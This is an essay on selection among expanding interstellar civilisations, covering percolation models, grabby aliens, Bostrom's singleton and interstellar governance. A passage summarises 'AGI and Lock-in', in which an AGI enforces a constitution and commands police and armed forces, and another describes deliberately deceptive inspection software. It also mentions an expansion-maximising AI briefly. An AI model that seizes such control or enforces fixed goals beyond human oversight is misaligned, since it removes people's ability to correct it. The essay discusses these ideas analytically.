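In 1983, Sagan and Newman predicted that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves and that the survivors would have learned to live with others in mutual respect. They thought the societies that lasted long enough to colonise much of the galaxy would therefore be the least likely to build empires.

Sagan and Newman also argued that selection would favour caution within a civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes their example of a society of immortals, which would need strict population control. Because interstellar flight is more dangerous than staying at home, individuals who didn't care strongly about living as long as possible would gradually disappear, leaving a society committed to stasis. But this describes only the home population, which loses the people who leave whether they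 die in flight or found a thriving colony, just as a small island loses its long-winged birds. Selection could make the home planet more cautious while the descendants of those who left kept spreading.

Papagiannis argued that only civilisations without material growth would survive, because no civilisation could transport resources between stars. There is a strong case against indefinite growth, since consumption growing by 1 per cent a year would increase by a factor of about 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) similarly questions forecasts that assume continuous exponential growth and expansion across the galaxy.

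A civilisation with zero growth at home could still found colonies elsewhere, since it could keep its consumption constant and set aside a little for a ship every few thousand years. *Sustainability*, a paper on galactic colonisation, uses the Pacific island of Tikopia as an example of successful restraint. The islanders replaced the natural ecosystem with gardens that imitated it, and gave up their pigs because the animals damaged the gardens. The paper also applies ecology's distinction between r-selection, which favours rapid reproduction where room is plentiful, and K-selection, which favours competing well where resources are scarce. A galaxy could have both, with rapid settlers at the edge of settled space and restrained societies behind them.

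### One exception, if it lasts

The standard reply to predictions of restraint is that a single exception would be enough. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* explains that the astrophysicist Michael Hart doubted that every member of every alien species would avoid colonisation forever. If each of 1,000 civilisations had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them did would be about 37 per cent. With 10,000 civilisations, it would be one in 22,000.

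This calculation assumes that civilisations decide independently. If building starships always required weapons that destroyed the civilisations that built them, there would be no exceptions, however many arose. Sagan and Newman expected the adaptation to peaceful life to apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". They recognised that their argument needed near-universal restraint, but very few evolved or learned traits are that uniform.

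In a mailing-list message, *RE: Kardeshev is pre-Spike thinking*, Brown (2000) imagined a population in which 99.999999999 per cent chose not to replicate, leaving one replicator in 100 billion. If the replicators doubled each generation and had enough room, they would be the majority after 37 generations. Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that this would happen only if the replicators kept their desire to replicate and nothing constrained them. Brown answered that selection needs only an environment in which it can operate.

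Replicators can multiply even if some of their descendants lose the desire to replicate. If each replicator has two descendants, the number of replicators grows as long as more than half of the descendants keep the desire. If fewer than half keep it, the line dies out, so a single civilisation that wants to replicate isn't enough to sustain expansion. A civilisation that already controls the territory could also stop the replicators while they are still few.

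### When some colonies stop

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, adds geography to this argument. In his model, which Wiley later repeated, colonists can fly directly only a limited distance, and each colony soon develops its own culture because messages take so long. A new colony either goes on to found others, with probability P, or never does. This makes settlement a percolation problem, like whether a liquid can seep through a porous stone.

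Suppose every colony has five unsettled neighbours and no two colonies try to settle the same star. A colony that expands then has an average of 5 × P daughters that expand too. If P is 0.1, one expanding civilisation leads to an average of two expanding systems, including the first. If P is 0.19, the average is 20. If P is above 0.2, the expansion may never end. In a real galaxy, colonies often share neighbours, so the critical value is higher. On a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours, it is about 0.31.

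Below the critical value, every expansion eventually stops. Far enough above it, the settled region surrounds small empty pockets bordered by colonies that don't expand. Close to the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be extremely large. Landis proposed this as a reason why no aliens have visited us, since the Sun could be in one of the empty regions.

The explanation works only if P is not far above the critical value, since otherwise the empty regions are small. It also requires that the colonies around an empty region never decide to start expanding. When Wiley let colonies change that decision, settlers could eventually reach every site.

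The threshold also affects selection between civilisations. Suppose one civilisation's colonies continue expanding with probability 0.25 and another's with probability 0.4, on the cubic grid. The first civilisation always stops, while the second may fill most of the galaxy. A third civilisation with a probability of 0.9 would hold more territory than the second, but the difference would be far smaller than that between the first two. Selection would strongly favour civilisations that expand persistently enough to pass the threshold, but would only weakly favour those that value nothing except expansion.

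Chance would also make holdings unequal. Manasavi (2016), in *Interstellar Travel and Galactic Colonization*, uses the Yule process, a mathematical model of growth, and finds that a few civilisations are likely to have far more worlds than most. In the simplest Yule process, every colony is equally likely to found another at any moment. If identical civilisations start together and average 1,000 colonies each, the top tenth will have more than about 2,300 and the bottom tenth fewer than about 105. These differences come from early luck, because a civilisation with more colonies has more chances to found the next. A civilisation's size is therefore poor evidence of how much it values expansion.

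### Fast and lasting, but perhaps hard to see

The philosophers Friederich and Wenmackers accept that selection would favour civilisations that expand as fast as physics allows and don't die out. Others would hold much less territory unless they were far more numerous. If being both fast and long-lived is difficult but possible, the few civilisations that manage it will still hold the most territory. The arguments for restraint defeat this conclusion only if no civilisation can be both.

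However, Friederich and Wenmackers doubt that such civilisations must also transform their territory or prevent new civilisations from arising there. Hanson and colleagues suggested that rapid expansion may need a lot of energy, which would require visible construction around stars. Friederich and Wenmackers reply that building on that scale takes time, and that small probes could run on fuel from planets or the solar wind. They also think a civilisation might expand out of curiosity or to detect threats early, and neither motive would require it to rebuild everything it found.

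Friederich and Wenmackers also argue that selection might favour civilisations that are hard to see. Once fast civilisations meet, those that can share space may keep expanding through each other's territory, while those that insist on a monopoly have to stop or fight. Large visible changes could make a region less attractive to share, draw in more advanced rivals, or suggest hostile intentions. They admit that all this is speculative.

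Sharing territory would let a civilisation reach more places, but not necessarily use more resources. Two civilisations that need the same starlight gain nothing overall by living around the same star, but if one needs starlight and the other needs rock, both can gain. The argument for coexistence is therefore strongest for civilisations with different needs, and weakest where they all want as much energy as possible.

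Visibility also affects the evidence that grabby civilisations are fast. Hanson and colleagues reason that slow ones would appear as large altered regions in our sky, and we see none. If they travel at more than about 75 per cent of the speed of light, those close enough for us to see would probably have arrived already, and we wouldn't be here to look. The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such speeds need unrealistic energy and shielding. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, that the speed was inferred from data, not assumed.

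That inference fails if expansion leaves no visible trace. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) keeps much of the grabby model but argues that machines could expand quietly. On this view, the empty sky is evidence against civilisations that use the power of whole galaxies, but it doesn't rule out machines that use little power. Quiet civilisations could also expand more slowly and at more varied speeds than those in the original model, which would give selection between them more variation to act on.

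### Does territory count as natural selection?

A civilisation can grow by a million galaxies without producing any offspring. The philosopher Margarida Hermida, in *Natural Selection of Independently Originated Life Clades*, argues that natural selection can still act on life with separate origins. Each of her clades contains everything descended from one origin of life, so Earth's microbes and people, and any descendants of theirs on Mars, belong to the same clade.

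Such clades would plausibly differ, and some differences would help them survive. Suppose that every inhabited planet has an even chance of losing all its life in the next billion years. If the disasters are independent, a clade on one planet has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, while a clade on ten planets has a 99.9 per cent chance. This kind of selection can happen without direct contact. Hermida cites a biologist's example of two soil-dwelling animals that never meet, but whose genes compete for a place in the same gene pool. Clades could compete for habitable planets in the same way.

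Inheritance is harder to establish. The philosopher Samir Okasha objects that clades can't reproduce, because any new branch is still part of the original clade and so can't outlive it. Hermida answers that life on Mars could outlive life on Earth, even though both would belong to the same clade. She therefore treats settling a planet as "quasi-reproduction" and compares it to a plant sending out runners that can survive being cut off from it.

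Other theorists count spreading and lasting as fitness even without reproduction. Under their definition, a clade with more territory is fitter simply because it is harder to destroy. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, thinks persistence alone can't support a significant Darwinian process, because such a process needs something that allows multiplication.

If civilisations gain territory without reproducing, selection can change which kinds of life are common, but it can't build up new adaptations over generations. If each newly settled planet counts as an offspring, adaptations can build up, but the competing units include colonies that share an origin. Hermida is cautious about selection between whole planets' living systems because a small group of settlers carries little of what made life on its home planet last, and each new planet imposes different pressures.

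Hermida expects life in the universe to eventually consist of fewer but more widespread clades. She thinks they will mostly occupy small clusters of planets around the same star, because habitable planets are rare and far apart. That is much less territory than the millions of galaxies in the grabby model. The organisms that spread most widely might not be the ones that built the ships. Microbes may already have reached Mars on probes from Earth, although engineers took great care to prevent it.

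## Proposals for central coordination and fixed goals

Hanson's race for the frontier and the contest between Locusts and Eudaimonians both assume that no authority can control all the settlers. If one could, they might expand at whatever pace it chose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such an authority might be the only way to stop competition from eliminating most of what people value. He focused mainly on competition in an advanced economy, but he also cited Hanson's 1998 paper and extended the argument to space.

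### What competition might eliminate

In Bostrom's first scenario, people copy their minds into computers. These "uploads" can buy arithmetic or language skills from specialised programs more cheaply than they can maintain their own, and eventually they pay programs to make their decisions too. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted. The economy could end up full of highly intelligent systems, none of them conscious, with nobody to benefit from the wealth they produce. In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because humour, love, art and sport no longer help anyone to compete.

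Such pleasures might survive as signals, like the peacock's tail, since a mind that spends resources on poetry must have some to spare. Bostrom doubts this because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also verify its quality with fewer resources than a display would take, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

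Bostrom calls agents that keep these activities and remain conscious "eudaemonic". They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive with an ever smaller share of the total. As an invented example, suppose two groups start equally rich and earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its income on music and parties. After 300 years the second group is more than 100,000 times as rich as it was, but the first is about 18 times as rich as the second. Bostrom considers even this kind of outcome a disaster, because the first group has taken resources that could have supported something worthwhile.

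### The argument in four steps

Bostrom's case for a single authority depends on four claims:

1. Some of what we value uses resources that an agent could spend on growing or copying itself.
2. Some agents will give it up, and nobody can reliably prevent such agents from appearing.
3. Competition will last long enough for those agents to control nearly everything.
4. A group that protects costly values among its own members will lose ground to groups that don't.

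Nobody knows whether the activities we value will be a handicap. Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or reject this, and mainly aims to undermine confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes. For settlers, the size of the handicap also matters. A lineage that spends even 1 per cent of its resources on ends other than expansion becomes rare at the leading edge over hundreds of short hops, whereas Shulman's Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by postponing their spending.

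It is more certain that some agents will give up these activities. Error-correcting codes can prevent accidental changes to a mind's code, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine. Preventing every dangerous change might require a static society that banned experiments. Even that would fail if some people in the original population already wanted to copy themselves as often as possible, and Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some would.

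A small disadvantage takes longer to matter when competitors reproduce slowly. Uploads on one planet might double in number within days, so it could matter within a few years. A generation of settlers may take centuries, and there may be only a handful of generations if probes fly straight to other galaxies. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for the society that launches the first ships than for the settlers, unless the settlers travel in short hops.

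Bostrom suggests that a society could protect its eudaemonic members by taxing the efficient but worthless ways of life and subsidising the others. In the example above, a tax of about 11 per cent on the group that reinvests everything, paid to the group that gives parties, would let both grow at 4.4 per cent a year. But a neighbouring country that started equally rich, had no such tax and reinvested everything would grow at 5 per cent. After 300 years it would be about five times as rich. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. The first country might also foresee this and drop the tax long before the gap grew that large.

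Bostrom concludes that the authority must have no rivals. He calls this arrangement a singleton, a world order with only one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a moral code that people everywhere enforce. It might interfere very little in daily life.

This last step fails if defence is so much easier than attack that a poor country can safely ignore a rich one. Bostrom describes a way for eudaemonic agents to survive a war even if no singleton exists when it starts. If minds can prove that they have joined an alliance permanently, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for protection before the fighting, and those on the winning side would keep it for ever. He regards the winning alliance as a singleton that its members could have created with less waste and risk.

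### How far an authority could reach

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson says the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive settlement of other stars becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced fleets after colonists who break the rules. It loses this advantage as growth and invention slow. Colonists near a fast-moving frontier can then ignore threats and rewards from far behind.

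In the worked example from Hanson's model, a colony waits 272 years before launching its seeds, and ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light. Suppose a colony breaks the rules as soon as it lands, and somebody there reports it immediately. If the colony is 10 light years from home, the report takes 10 years and a fleet takes 100, so the fleet arrives 162 years before the first launch. If the colony is 100 light years away, the fleet arrives after 1,100 years. By then the colony's seeds have founded new colonies, whose own seeds are about to land 160 light years from home.

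The fleet arrives in time only if the colony's distance from home, d, satisfies

d + d/v ≤ 272

where v is the fleet's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is about 25 light years. At half the speed of light it is 91, and no fleet, however fast, could do better than 136.

A fleet could fly past the older colonies and chase the frontier. If it left when the report from 100 light years away arrived, the first colonists it could catch before they launched ships of their own would be 220 light years from home, and it would reach them 2,300 years after the offence. But with the survival rates in the worked example, only about one ship in 3.6 billion would complete the journey. A fleet that stopped to rebuild itself as often as the settlers did would never catch them.

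### Controlling launches

A central authority could prevent a race to expand by deciding who leaves. *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting attempts to seize resources beyond Earth, to keep options open. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to keep itself stable.

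Launches might be difficult to police. Accelerating a replicator as small as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram design to a tenth of the speed of light would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in four hours, not counting losses or the fuel needed to slow down. Such a launch is impossible today because nobody can build the replicator. Once many groups could build one, an authority would have to control the replicators as well as the launch sites.

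Waiting loses little if the nearest rival civilisation is a billion light years away, but settlers who want to leave could reasonably ask how long they must wait and who decides. Control over launches from Earth also lasts for only one generation of colonies, because every successful colony becomes a new launch site.

### Claims to stars that nobody has reached

In Hanson's model, each oasis belongs to whoever lands first. If a court could award a star system before anyone arrived and enforce its decision, arriving first would not secure ownership, and much of the reward for speed would disappear.

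Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. A country whose ship reached another star first would therefore have no legal right to annex it. But the article refers only to national appropriation. Many lawyers think that private ownership of territory is also ruled out, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space, though neither article states this outright. Article II also does not settle who owns material that a company has mined. The United States and Luxembourg passed laws recognising private ownership of such material in 2015 and 2017 respectively, but whether these laws are compatible with the treaty is disputed.

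The treaty leaves a larger gap for settlers. It bans national annexation but offers no other way to divide up star systems, and it creates no police force. A state can withdraw on a year's notice, and a colony that declared independence might not consider itself bound by the treaty.

The philosopher William MacAskill compares some ways of dividing star systems in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A finders-keepers rule would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. A more principled procedure could still rest on mistaken principles. If star systems are easy to defend, the first allocation might last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trades.

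Strong defences protect a claim only once the owner has settled there, and until then they help trespassers. If oases are as easy to defend as Hanson thinks, an owner who arrived a century after a squatter could not evict him. The owner could send a small guard ahead, but it would have to arrive before any squatter, which brings back the race. A court might be able to destroy the squatter's colony with long-range weapons, but it would risk ruining the system it was trying to protect.

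### Goals fixed before departure

Bostrom proposes to solve the problem of distance by sending only colonists who want to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require them to make sure their descendants wanted the same.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution could preserve its goals. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would give the AGI control over the police and armed forces, or build AI police and soldiers that obeyed the AGI's rulings, and keep copies of the AGI in several places. The goals of later versions might drift as they learned, so the power could reload the original to check whether they had changed. A ship could also carry the original, so the colony would not have to wait for rulings from home.

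In *AGI and Lock-in*, value lock-in happens when powerful actors who could have adopted many different values become very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set. Society can still change after this happens.

If every colony enforces the same rules, the nearest police may be 20 light years away instead of 1,000. Loyal neighbours could then reach an offender before its first launch, even at the leading edge. This works only if offenders are rare, because a cluster of them could protect each other.

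Bostrom proposes that safety standards should improve with technology, so that the chance of a new colony defecting approaches zero. The speed of this decline matters because a growing wave founds more colonies in each generation. Suppose that generation n founds 10n² colonies, and each has a one in a million chance of defecting. If that chance stays constant, about 124 colonies defect over 333 generations. If it falls in proportion to 1/n, the probability that at least one colony defects is 43 per cent. If it halves with every generation, that probability is about one in 8,000.

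Verifying a machine's goals may be harder than copying them, especially if rivals build the machine together. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but was designed to give false results. The winning program altered how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. Groups that jointly built an enforcer for their colonies would have to worry about similar tricks.

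Fixing goals does not prevent selection if the ships leave with different ones. If half the ships have goals that require haste and half have goals that require caution, the hasty ships take over the leading edge. To prevent selection, everyone who leaves would have to follow the same rules about expansion.

### Could anyone govern the colonies?

Phil Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, thinks distance would make government impossible. Torres summarised the argument in *Nautilus* in 2018, taking inspiration from *Dark Skies*, a then-forthcoming book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Torres expects settlers to divide into many species, partly through natural selection but mostly because they will alter their bodies and minds. These species would have different languages, religions and ways of thinking, and would find it hard to trust each other. One colony's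 defences would look to its neighbour like preparations for an attack, so both might arm themselves even if neither wanted a war.

On Earth, a state can break this cycle by enforcing the law. Torres thinks this would fail in space. One example is Gliese 581 d, a planet 20.4 light years away (astronomers now doubt that it exists). A call for help from there would take two decades to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would then take about 80 years to arrive. Torres thinks threats of retaliation would fail too. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim might not know who had attacked, and a frightened colony might strike first.

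Ćirković (2019) argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would cause some of the problems Torres describes.

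Ćirković also thinks that interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile. Invaders would use up a lot of resources on a long flight, then face defenders who had far more and could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. This is a good argument against wars of plunder but a weaker one against wars started out of fear. A colony that attacks because it fears its neighbour doesn't need the neighbour's resources, so a weapon that can only destroy would be enough.

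Some of Ćirković's other claims are hard to reconcile. He expects minds that no longer reproduce biologically to leave behind aggression and the tendency to fill every available niche. But he also argues that an AI trying to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one trying to make as many paperclips as possible, and would be more likely to fill the universe with its own values. That would be selection for expansion without biological reproduction.

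A singleton could govern remote colonies only through rules that the colonists took with them, if Torres is right about distance. Contrary to Bostrom's fourth claim, a settled colony might keep values that put it at a competitive disadvantage even without a singleton, if Ćirković is right about defence. But neither distance nor strong defences would stop colonies from racing for unsettled stars.

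### Will humanity choose, or will competition?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less well fed and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. This allowed farming to spread across most of the world even if nobody preferred it.

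Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. The first is a world government, and the second is strong coordination among independent powers. For example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to draw lots for fishing spots and then move along one place each day, and they enforced the system themselves. The third is a defensive advantage so strong that communities can ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders may have kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

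If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

The second probability assumes that there is no world government, and the third that there is no strong coordination either. Someone who puts the three at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 must accept at least a 21 per cent chance that competition will decide the future. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to put each at about 0.2. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers, and adds that the result should be lower if humanity might go extinct first.

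A brief period of central coordination would not be enough, because a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable. A defensive advantage would help settlers mainly after they had divided the territory, so, like the Eudaimonians, they might have to race first and live by their other values later. Assadi is unsure whether people would be willing to wait that long.

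### Permanent mistakes

Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Until now, death has limited how long any ruler could hold power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A future dictator could also design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then not need to watch or frighten them.

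Well-meaning people could make lasting mistakes too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress without intending harm.

Leaders can gain permanent control without planning for it from the start. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure their position for another twenty, and then another forty. An authority set up to supervise the first launches could extend its powers in this way.

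An authority could limit the damage with a narrower rule that fixed only the procedure for claiming new systems, left colonies free to live as they liked, and allowed amendments. But colonies that wanted to expand faster could then abolish the rule by amendment.

How much risk of oppression is acceptable depends on how much competition would otherwise destroy. Suppose that a good singleton is worth 1, an oppressive one −1 and an uncoordinated future u, and that a singleton has a probability q of becoming oppressive. Creating one is better on average only if

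1 − 2q > u

If competition would leave a tenth of the potential value, u is 0.1, and a risk of up to 45 per cent would be worth accepting. If Eudaimonians would keep half the universe anyway, as in Shulman's example, the limit is 25 per cent. If nearly all settlers were as patient as the Eudaimonians and u was 0.9, the limit would be 5 per cent.
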